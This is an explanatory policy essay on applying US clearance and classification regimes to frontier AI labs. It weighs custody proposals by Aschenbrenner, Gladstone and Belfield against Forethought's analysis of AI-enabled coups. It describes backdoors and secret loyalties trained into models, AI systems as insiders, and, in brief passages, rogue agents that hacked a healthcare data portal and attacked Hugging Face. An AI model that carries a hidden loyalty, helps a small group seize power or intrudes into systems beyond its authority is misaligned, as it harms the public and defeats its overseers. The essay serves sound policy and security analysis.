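# State Security Controls in AI Labs and the Risk of Moving the Insider into Government

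## What a state security regime is, and whom it is meant to stop

A state security regime is the set of rules a government uses to decide who may see, handle or use what it considers most dangerous. In the United States, it covers weapons designs, codes, intelligence and military plans, and several million officials, soldiers and contractors work under it. A security clearance is a government decision to trust a person with classified information, which the government can withdraw. Classification is a legal marking that restricts information to cleared people who need it for their work.

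Some people want to extend this regime to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They mainly want to protect the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The threat they fear is insiders, people who already have access to a lab's buildings and computers. Critics reply that a government that takes charge of the models will also have insiders.

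### Who counts as an insider

US agencies define insider risk broadly. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the official definitions to two elements: someone has authorised access to information, systems or staff, and then acts in a way that can damage national security, deliberately or not. That definition covers careless clerks as well as spies. The debate over AI labs is mostly about deliberate acts, so the insider who matters here is someone who misuses access that an organisation properly gave them. They may be an employee, a contractor, an official or the leader of the whole enterprise.

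Ordinary computer security does little against insiders. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that they start with valid credentials and know the systems. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden tampering with models, lists foreign intelligence recruits, ideologues and people with a personal grievance as possible insiders. Others, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), are impostors who take remote IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and sometimes run "laptop farms" to get into company systems.

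A person's seniority is little reason to trust them. *AI Integrity* counts both executives and junior engineers among the possible insiders. Junior engineers work directly on training data and weights, and they attract less notice than executives do.

Pistillo and colleagues also worry that an AI model could be an insider. Models now run on the US military's classified networks, with access to secrets and to cleared staff. Most insider programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover models. The historical cases all concern people, but a model that a human insider had secretly trained to obey him would be an insider too.

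### Theft, sabotage and secret use

The simplest thing a disloyal employee can do is copy a model's weights and leave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief gets the model without paying to develop it and can run it without the developer's safeguards. According to the report, there was no known case of weight theft that was both confirmed and public as of December 2025. However, a US court has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including custom hardware designs, for China's benefit.

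A saboteur leaves the model in place but can reduce its capabilities, waste its computing power or make it unreliable. *AI Integrity* places these among the easier attacks. There is little public evidence of sabotage, though a Chinese news source cited by Reuters alleged that an intern altered code to disrupt a model's training.

Secret use means making the system serve private ends while it appears to serve its owner. An insider might run an unreleased model on a project of his own. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists misuse by privileged employees and contractors as a risk separate from theft. He might also alter the model by adding a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, or a secret loyalty, which is a trained disposition to advance one person's or group's interests without revealing it to anyone else. *AI Integrity* ranks sophisticated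 secret loyalties as the hardest of these attacks to carry out.

For an ordinary commercial model, theft probably does the most harm. But suppose a system were decisive, so that whoever directed it could overpower or outwit every rival, including the government. A thief would create a second holder of the technology, but the first holder would keep its copy and could respond. A saboteur would deprive the owner of an advantage without gaining one. Someone who secretly used the system would have the whole advantage, while everyone who could resist would still believe that the system worked for its lawful owner.

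Secret use is also harder to detect than theft or sabotage. Theft moves data out of the building and sabotage tends to show up in performance, but misuse by someone with permission to run the model can look like normal work. The temptation also grows with the power at stake, and *AI Integrity* warns that executives may face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert their systems when capabilities jump. All of this assumes that some system will be decisive. Anyone who doubts that has good reason to prioritize stopping foreign theft, the danger the clearance system is best equipped to meet.

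### What happens to a new employee

When an engineer joins a US company to work on a classified project, the company itself has already been vetted. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, examines firms for a facility clearance and looks into foreign ownership, control or influence. DCSA aims to complete that vetting within 14 days in 90% of cases.

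The government, not her employer, conducts the engineer's **background investigation**. *Executive Order 12968*, issued in 1995 and amended by later presidents, sets the basic rules. She must give investigators written consent to obtain her bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records for as long as she has access and for three years afterwards. They may use that consent only if there are signs of a leak, heavy debt or unexplained wealth.

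Normally, only US citizens are eligible for access to classified information. An agency may give limited access to a foreign national with special expertise, but only if investigators can check the previous ten years of the person's life. The access can't exceed the level that the US government would release to that person's country.

The wait for a clearance is shorter than it was. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, DCSA took 82 days for investigations in the category that includes Top Secret clearances and 57 days in the category that includes Secret ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Roughly 80 per cent of vetted workers can join their agency before a final decision, according to the Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies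 supplied data. But temporary access to classified information during an investigation requires exceptional circumstances and a written justification.

**Adjudication.** Trained adjudicators then weigh the file. DCSA makes 85 per cent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Adjudicators apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. The guidelines have thirteen headings: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Adjudicators consider the "whole person", including how serious and how recent any misconduct was and whether it is likely to recur. They must resolve any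 doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

Most of those headings help to find people who are careless or whom an outsider could bribe or blackmail. The first is more relevant to the problem of secret use, since sympathy with people who would use unconstitutional means to overthrow or influence the government may disqualify an applicant. But the drafters admit that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators, so an ambitious person with a clean record will probably pass.

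If an agency denies or revokes the engineer's clearance, she receives as full an explanation as national security permits. She may hire a lawyer, reply in writing and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The agency head can decide the appeal personally instead of the panel, and can withhold a step in the process by certifying that it would reveal classified information. Under the 1995 order, these review procedures create no procedural or substantive rights.

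The guidelines do not cover the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or federal judges appointed by the President. For them, election or appointment takes the place of vetting by an adjudicator. The system was not designed to stop a president, and whether that is a flaw depends on whether one counts these officeholders as possible insiders.

The engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement before she sees anything, and she is vetted continuously from then on. Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes the older system, in which investigators rechecked people with a Secret clearance every ten years and those with Top Secret every five. DCSA ended those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Automated record searches now produce alerts for security staff to review, and an alert can lead to a new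 investigation.

*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the continuous vetting system covers about 948,000 industry employees, who make up roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. The Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and rated 92 per cent of them low-risk. The Performance Accountability Council says the system has turned up useful information that nobody had reported. But it also found that alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, and it rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk "poor".

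**Classification levels.** Clearance levels correspond to the classification levels of information. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials they authorize in writing make the original decision to classify information.

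An official who significantly doubts that something needs to be classified must leave it unclassified. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. An employee who suspects they have done so can challenge the marking. An appeals panel with members from six executive bodies will hear the case, but the President can change its decision.

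**Need to know.** Even a Top Secret clearance does not give an engineer access to any particular file. Whoever holds the information must first determine that the engineer needs it for a lawful and authorised government function. This decision is made much lower in the hierarchy than the others, often by a colleague, and under the 1995 order holders must challenge requests that look unfounded. Supporters of clearances for AI labs want to reduce the number of people who can reach a given secret, and need to know is the part of the regime that does this most directly.

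**Compartments.** For an exceptional threat, a few senior officials can set up a special access program, a compartment open only to a short list of people who meet stricter conditions. The Obama administration's order gives this power to the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the heads of four departments (Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State) and the principal deputy of each, and the President can authorise others. The Information Security Oversight Office, which checks how agencies use classification, normally has access to these programs, but for the most sensitive ones an agency head may admit only the office's director. A compartment for a powerful AI model would therefore keep out most of the people who might notice the model being misused, as well as thieves.

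**Secure rooms, monitoring and penalties.** Classified material may not leave official premises without authorisation, so the engineer will do much of her work in approved rooms and on separate networks. Agencies monitor what users do on those networks, which Pistillo and colleagues list as an established defence against human insiders. An agency can punish a breach of the access rules with a reprimand, suspension without pay or dismissal. For serious offences, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which are decided by a court. The earlier decisions are all made within the executive branch.

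### From help with vetting to ownership

A government can apply these procedures to an AI lab without taking it over. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in The Cairo Review, describes stages of escalation from visibility to conditional permission, then operational integration, and finally formal nationalization. The table adds a milder step than any of these, help with vetting, and separates custody from ownership.

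| Degree of involvement | What the government does | Who controls the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted vetting | Investigates lab staff and shares intelligence about threats | The company |
| Visibility | Receives reports and test results, or tests models before release | The company |
| Conditional permission | Restricts certain users, deployments or releases of weights | The company, within limits that officials set |
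| Classified work in a private company | Clears staff, approves secure facilities and directs some computing capacity | Shared, with officials in charge of the classified part |
| State custody | Holds the models, or decides who may use, copy or release them | The government, whoever owns the company |
| Ownership | Owns the company or its models | The government |

The case for the first step is fairly modest. *AI Security Priorities* says the commercial background checks that most technology companies use are insufficient against foreign recruitment. Clearances, or something like them, would also help labs divide sensitive work into compartments and read classified intelligence about the people trying to steal from them.

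A clearance alone, however, does not make a lab's model a state secret. Under the Obama administration's order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. On a plain reading, this excludes a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers. By contrast, US law treats nuclear weapons information as Restricted Data, which is secret from its creation, whoever produced it. To apply the full regime to a commercial model, the government would need a contract, some form of custody or a new statute.

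Ownership may matter least of the features in the table. A commentator in The Cairo Review argues that the word "nationalization" obscures the real issues, which are custody, access and the authority to release a model. He expects US labs to end up much like defence contractors, privately owned but with clearances, classified interfaces, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. He thinks this arrangement, often called "soft" nationalization, has already begun. He also argues that the Chinese state has less need to seize private firms because it has so many ways to steer them. Even if his forecasts prove wrong, an official who can order or forbid a model's release has power over it without owning any of the company.

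Each step down the table gives officials more say over the model. Need-to-know rules and compartments may well shrink the group of lab employees who can reach the weights, but government custody brings in agency heads, contractors, military users and political leaders, some of whom never go through clearance adjudication. The cases therefore test whether such a regime reduces the number of people who could abuse the technology or changes who they are. It could do both, leaving a smaller group that has more power and fewer people around to witness abuse.

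## Proposals to put frontier AI under government custody

People who want the US government to take charge of frontier AI know that this would give officials great power, but they think leaving that power with private companies would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in 2024. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, published a more detailed plan in 2025, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge has proposed a project that the United States would share with its allies. All four want state agencies to guard the models, but they differ in how much they worry about whoever would command the project.

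### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner used to work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time he published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental work. He therefore had a financial stake in his predictions. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the series useful but warned that it relied heavily on speculation.

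His argument starts with espionage. In the essay *Lock down the labs*, he wrote that a foreign state could wipe out an American lead by copying a model's weights or learning the methods used to train it. He wrote that thousands of lab employees had access to the most important secrets with basically no background checks. Yet probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough, and a lab could vet those people, separate their work and watch them closely.

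Holding off Chinese intelligence would take much stricter security. Data centres would have no outside connections and would be as well guarded as the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. More than one person would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep testing the defences by trying to break in.

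In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with the labs to be closer to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so it would not have to buy them. The arrangement might be a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He notes that companies would have a far larger role than they do in the nuclear weapons programme, where they make components but are never allowed to possess a finished weapon.

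The government, however, would take command. He thinks a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) could plausibly overthrow the state, and that unvetted employees could go rogue without anyone noticing. He relies mostly on existing checks on the armed forces to restrain the government's own commanders, including the constitution, the courts and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders. He also suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, because the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the Vice President. But he admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances would be.

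### Gladstone's plan for a national project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives much more space to the problem of command. It is based on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, constitutional lawyers and former special forces and intelligence officers. Most are anonymous and the published text has large redactions, so readers cannot check the more alarming claims.

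One of those claims is about rogue staff. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One could have given users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said people had reported both flaws to management, but nobody fixed them for months.

Harris and Harris want investigators to look into the family ties and travel of everyone on the project, and to monitor their communications, phones and laptops. They don't trust the ordinary clearance system for this because security professionals told them that it is too slow and ignores much public and commercial data. One expert said that it might miss a criminal record in one county if the person had moved across the country. They would rather have the government certify faster private checks, and have an executive order allow labs to hire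 and dismiss people based on the results.

The proposed project would be a public-private partnership under one department, probably Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security. Most of the specialists consulted for the proposal, some of them in government, doubted that officials could run the project well from day to day. Officials would therefore supervise it in general terms and closely monitor only security, control of the AI itself and the chain of command.

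They worry that the chain of command might give a political appointee on a four-year term more power than any leader in history, and that the appointee could use the AI system to deceive or bypass superiors. They therefore want the leaders responsible for strategy, security and AI control to approve major training runs jointly. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, because lab policy teams filter what the government hears. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and staff would have a duty to report problems. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to query it alone.

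Secrecy requires keeping the group in charge small, but more people need to know what the group is doing to protect against abuse. Harris and Harris acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. They leave open how many people must consent to a major decision and who would test the commanders for signs of duress or foreign influence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) addresses the same design problem and proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

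### Belfield's partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, leading companies and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States leads. The partners would pool money to build a very large computing cluster in the United States and train frontier models there. The project might keep the weights in one place and offer access over a network, or transfer them to licensed companies and agencies in member countries.

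US security agencies would run the project's physical, computer and personnel security. Belfield thinks the US government would also make the final decisions, after notifying and consulting allies and companies. They would have no vote, but they could object or withdraw, and he expects this to make it harder for one leader to make a reckless decision in secret.

He also ranks private, national and allied projects against seven criteria. A private project comes last on legitimacy, security and safety, and first only on feasibility. A national project comes first on security, but last on peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. An allied project comes first on five criteria, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, but he rates a purely national project as both the most secure and the most open to misuse, even though he is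 arguing for government involvement.

The allies' leverage from threatening to leave would probably weaken over time. An ally that withdraws before a model is trained takes away its money and perhaps its chip-making equipment. After training, the weights are in the United States under American guard, so the US government can continue without the ally.

| | Aschenbrenner | Harris and Harris | Belfield |
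|---|---|---|---|
| Who would own the project | Companies under contract, or a joint venture with the government | A public-private partnership | A partnership of the US, its allies and companies |
| Whom the state would vet | Research and data-centre staff | Everyone on the project, partly through certified private checks | Project staff, through US agencies |
| Who would command | The US government | A US department, probably Energy, that supervises the partnership | The US government, after consulting partners |
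| What would restrain the commander | Courts, constitutional norms, Senate confirmation and allies | Joint approval, direct access to researchers and protection for whistleblowers | Partners' power to object or leave, and oversight by Congress and the courts |

### RAND's five security levels

All three proposals draw on a scale that Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published in 2024. The scale grades a lab by the strongest attacker the lab could probably stop from stealing its weights.

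| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Harris and Harris write that Level 5 requires a lab to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, disable most communication in the hardware itself, rigorously inspect devices, and formally verify key hardware components. The lab also needs defences against side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from physical traces such as a machine's timing or power use. A former Israeli intelligence hacker told them that reaching this level would be "really hard".

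Government help matters most against the most capable states, because they use methods that companies have never seen. Intelligence agencies know more about these methods, partly because they carry out similar operations themselves. Belfield adds two reasons for government involvement. A US company may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it to, and a lab that adopted the strictest rules alone would lose staff to competitors and move more slowly than they do.

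RAND's security scale puts insiders at Level 3, below the levels where the state is most needed. A well-run company might handle an employee acting for his own ends, but would find it much harder to deal with one whose family a foreign government is threatening. The scale is therefore a better argument for state help against foreign intelligence than for state custody as a guard against ambitious staff.

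In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met even Level 3. Harris and Harris reported in April 2025 that labs had improved somewhat but remained completely inadequate against state attackers. Work on Level 5, the highest level, is still at the design stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a draft standard, a roadmap, prototypes and proposals for joint research with the government. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, wants to give US labs the option of Level 5 within three years, which implies that they do not yet have it.

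### Testing the argument for custody

Put together, the proposals make an argument in four steps:

1. Insiders are a weak point at frontier AI labs.
2. Companies lack the powers to investigate and punish them properly.
3. The state has those powers.
4. If a system could decide who rules, an elected government has a better claim to command it than a company does.

There is good reason to think insiders are a weak point. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a ten-minute conversation between experts could pass on a technique that makes training ten times more efficient, which securing the weights would not prevent. The scale of actual losses is less clear. Harris and Harris, citing unnamed officials, say the labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft. Harris and Harris's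 evidence is also mostly about foreign spies. They and Aschenbrenner say much less about employees who might secretly use a model for their own ends, though Aschenbrenner's rule that several people must approve any code would help guard against this.

Companies lack only some of the powers needed to secure their models. Aschenbrenner says that only the state can vet people intensively and threaten to imprison those who leak. But prosecutors can already charge people who steal from a private company, as the conviction of the former Google engineer shows. Aschenbrenner also praises trading firms that keep valuable secrets, even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. Harris and Harris think good private background checks are better and faster than government clearances. A company cannot search intelligence files or strike back at a foreign service, but the government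 can do both for a lab without taking custody of its models.

The state's powers are undisputed, but they have not always prevented espionage. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect, and his own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, who worked inside that government project's security perimeter. The proposals would probably make spying harder, but none of them presents evidence on how often cleared government staff misuse access compared with lab staff. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether moving the models into government custody reduces the danger from insiders.

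The case for government custody is strongest, in principle, in its claim about elected government. A chief executive answers to a board and shareholders, and the rest of the public cannot remove him. Aschenbrenner says that the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He appears to mean OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He argues that constitutional government, by contrast, has long kept the army from seizing power. Anyone who believes in democracy should find this persuasive as an argument about who has the right to command.

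It is less informative about whether the commander would obey the rules. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive attempting a coup might not need his employees' cooperation, because AI would have taken over most of their work. If so, an official might not need soldiers or civil servants either, and generals who refuse illegal orders would be a much weaker safeguard. The relocation objection rests mainly on this risk of a coup by officials. Harris and Harris recognize the risk but still prefer a US project, because they think a superintelligence under Xi Jinping would have no checks at all. That gives Americans a reason to want their country to win a race with China, but it doesn't settle whether their government or a private lab should hold the models.

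The argument supports state help with counterintelligence and some public authority over decisive systems, but it doesn't yet justify giving one body control of the models, the vetting and the command. A government could help with counterintelligence while courts, Congress or outside bodies kept a share of control, as in later proposals for several key-holders.

### Practical objections

**Foreign talent.** A senior researcher at a leading US lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of the lab's researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. If this one person's estimate is even roughly right, admitting only citizens could badly weaken an American project. Harris and Harris would expand the Limited Access Authorization, the existing exception for foreign experts. But it covers only information that can be released to the expert's home country, which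 would probably leave Chinese nationals with nothing useful to see. The project would then have to do without them unless Congress or the President rewrote the rules.

Government custody could slow the work. Belfield compares working in a SCIF to working inside a shipping container. Staff at many government sites cannot bring in their phones, and they may need permission to attend a conference abroad. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* predicts that an AI version of the Manhattan Project would need even stricter security than most such facilities. In a separate study of seven US security regimes, RAND warned that overly strict rules could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness.

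Aschenbrenner replies that security is a collective problem. A single lab falls behind its rivals if security slows it by 10 per cent, but the country gains if every lab accepts the delay and China can no longer copy the results. He also thinks that a gradual tightening would do less damage than a sudden crackdown. This argument holds if the delay is about 10 per cent, but he gives that figure only as an illustration. Belfield expects severe effects on recruitment and speed. Secrecy also protects only what rivals can't discover for themselves, and Harris and Harris credit the Chinese lab DeepSeek with three simple techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient. A strict regime could therefore do more harm than good, and nobody has good estimates of the harm or the benefit.

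**Poor management.** Secrecy can make decisions worse as well as slower. Belfield blames it for Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans overestimated Soviet forces because few people could check the claims. To counter this, he suggests open internal debate, protection for whistleblowers and strong oversight by Congress and the courts. Aschenbrenner doesn't promise that a government project would be competent, but he argues that startups racing each other would do worse.

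**Provoking rivals.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state racing openly for superintelligence invites sabotage, and that a "Manhattan Project" would make the race obvious to everyone. Rivals who feared permanent domination could target the state's data centres with cyberattacks and, if necessary, missiles.

Harris and Harris agree that the United States couldn't hide such a project, because it would use too much energy. A former special forces operator also told them that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key part of a data centre, and the centre's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. But they argue that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke China as much as a government project would. That seems right if the lab is that close. Before then, a private company selling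 a product is probably less alarming than a military programme, especially since they want theirs to include offensive operations against rivals from the start. Belfield's partnership would be more reassuring, because a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with so many allies and companies involved.

Writers who expect "soft" nationalization doubt that Washington will take over the labs outright. Belfield gives the main reasons. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them without payment would bring years of lawsuits. Technology firms make up about a third of the value of the main US stock index, so cutting their profits could damage the whole market. The law the government would most likely use, the Defense Production Act, mainly lets it require companies to fill its orders first.

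The government could use gentler measures to gain control of frontier AI. It could place permanent officials inside labs, require approval for large training runs, decide who may buy the most capable models, or demand board seats. Each measure might look like ordinary regulation, and officials could add another whenever a new danger appeared.

Leicht has less faith in the limits, arguing in *Locked Down* that modern states have the means to lock a technology down and will drop their commitment to free markets once the danger is visible enough. Aschenbrenner's forecast is closer to the soft nationalizers' than it looks. He already expects contracts and joint ventures instead of outright ownership, so they disagree mainly about whether the labs will merge into one project.

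The softer version gives officials influence over the models but leaves the weights, and the employees who can access them, in the company. Unless the new rules also reduce access, the country will have two groups of possible insiders, the officials and the employees.

### The forecasts and the position in October 2026

Aschenbrenner presented his project mainly as a prediction. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027. The labs would then merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and the project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. As of October 2026, the leading labs are still competing private companies, and no government project has absorbed them. His forecast has about two years left, so it is too early to call it wrong.

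Aschenbrenner was closer to right about what would alarm people. One of his examples was an AI system that hacked critical infrastructure on its own. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists reports that a rogue OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's universal healthcare system. The same article describes bipartisan US legislation that raised the possibility of government intervention to shut down dangerous AI. Closer cooperation has also begun. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* says that three nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, are already integrating AI into their research. Such partnerships and emergency powers look more like soft nationalization than like Aschenbrenner's merged project.

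Some politicians have raised full nationalization. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and have it develop options for overseeing superintelligence, including potential nationalization. The bill would not require a plan to carry out nationalization. Altman, who runs OpenAI, has remarked that a government project might be better.

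Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 call for public ownership is instead meant to share the profits of AI. That need not change who has access to the models. A public fund could hold half of a lab's shares while the company kept the weights and the same employees kept their access. Harris and Harris suggest almost the reverse, with the government supervising the project and private investors still earning returns from any models that it could safely sell. Public ownership could also give the government some custody if its shares carried votes. With enough votes, the government could appoint directors who would decide how the lab guards its models and whether it releases them.

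## The objection that custody moves the insider into government

When a government gains custody of a model, whether by contract, by order or by buying voting shares, its officials get access that only lab employees had before. The relocation objection is that custody therefore moves insider risk from companies to government instead of removing it. People who make it usually agree that lab employees could steal or misuse a model, but they doubt that officials are any safer. Some think officials are more dangerous because a government already commands soldiers, police and spies.

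The most detailed account of what such an official could do is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that one person or a very small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They also worry about the heads of AI companies, so their argument doesn't support leaving the companies alone. An earlier Forethought research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), compares several competing projects with a single one that works closely with the US government.

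### How AI could help someone seize power

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to turn out, police to make arrests and clerks to process the orders. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn someone, and the plot fails if enough of them do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI systems could do these jobs and answer only to the person at the top. The change could look like ordinary modernisation, since machines may be cheaper and faster, and the leader may not need anyone's cooperation by the time he gives an unlawful order.

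A company head has no army to automate, so this danger comes mainly from government. Merging the labs into a state project would increase it. Forethought expects any AGI project to work closely with the government, but thinks a single project would have the closest ties, partly because the President has limited attention to divide among projects. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and the government would no longer depend on independent suppliers who could refuse it.

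Giving a model a secret loyalty requires interfering with its training, so project leaders and senior technical staff have the best opportunity to do it. The danger grows as AI takes over AI development, because a disloyal model could train the same loyalty into its successors, which a government might then install in weapons.

Forethought thinks that a secret loyalty would probably be harder to detect in a single project, because fewer independent people would have the skill to find it. Rival labs also have a commercial reason to look for faults in each other's systems. In a merged project, the people with the skill to find a secret loyalty all work for the same organisation, and classification may stop them from telling anyone else. A single project would have fewer models to inspect and more money for inspecting them, so it might well catch a junior engineer who tampered with one, but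 it would be much less likely to catch the person who appoints the inspectors.

The third danger is exclusive access, where a few people keep the best systems for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe superhuman skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, which a small group could use to build up power before attempting a coup. Competition makes this harder. A company with close rivals has to sell its best models to keep its customers, so newspapers, courts and opposition parties can buy much the same tools as everyone else.

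A single project would have no such rivals in the West. Forethought suggests that the project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but officials could reverse that policy more easily than a company that depends on selling its models could stop selling them. The government can also limit access without creating a single project. By August 2026, according to Leicht, it had stopped Anthropic from widening access under Project Glasswing, a restricted release programme, and had told OpenAI to delay a series of models.

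### One project or several

Forethought finds advantages in a single project. Western labs would stop racing each other, which might leave more time for safety work. They would pool their computing power, and if that gave the United States a bigger lead over China, it would have time to pause when AI was about to surpass people. There would be fewer security systems to attack, and the government would help defend them. The weights would probably be harder to steal, so fewer criminals and small states could get them.

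Each advantage has a possible drawback. Regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes pushes them to do better safety work. China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. Officials who had promoted the project to the public as a race would find it awkward to stop. The security benefit is also uncertain because some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a merged project that employed far more people than the separate labs could be easier to penetrate.

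Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but Forethought calls the question very uncertain and published the analysis as a rough note. It says it would change its mind if the government could protect one project but not several, if somebody designed checks that a very powerful project could not ignore, or if the danger of AI escaping human control outweighed the danger of a coup. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher, and that a merger would reduce it, could reasonably accept more risk of a coup.

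The note compares one project with several, which is a different question from who owns them. A private monopoly would have many of the same faults as a state one. If the government guarded several separate labs, they could still check each other. The analysis is therefore a stronger argument against merging the labs, which Aschenbrenner predicted, than against state security. It also applies to soft nationalization if the same few officials can direct every lab, because the labs would then be only formally independent.

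Some supporters of a merger say it will happen anyway, so critics should help design a good one. They argue that training may become too expensive for more than one project, the leading lab may pull so far ahead that nobody can catch it, or the government may step in for national security. Forethought answers that rising costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. Forethought also thinks regulation could stop the leader from pulling away, and the government could get what it needs through defence contracts.

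### Leicht's liberal version

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts much more of the case for state control than most critics do. He thinks the security risks are real and the government will act on them. He was less sure when he wrote *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, where he questioned whether there was political support for treating AI as a security matter. He noted that when President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, Trump talked almost entirely about civilian uses.

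In his August 2026 essay, Leicht describes a transfer of power that requires no conspiracy. An alarming incident leads officials to impose a sweeping restriction. After industry protests, they withdraw part of it, but the rest stays in force and they add to it after the next incident. The labs comply with requests that aren't legally binding because they fear something worse and are increasingly frightened of their own products. An agency that sees each model before release can delay it simply by taking longer over its tests, without having to ban anything.

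Secrecy then protects the arrangement, because once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the expertise to make decisions, and outsiders can't check the claim. Leicht gives a recent example of the outside investigations the public could lose. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. He says many people would have felt much worse if an "underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency" had investigated instead.

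Leicht also thinks state control of AI could last longer than control of earlier technologies. A government that controls advanced chips and the best models can use those models to watch for anyone else developing similar ones. He does not expect to prevent state control, so he wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators to share in it.

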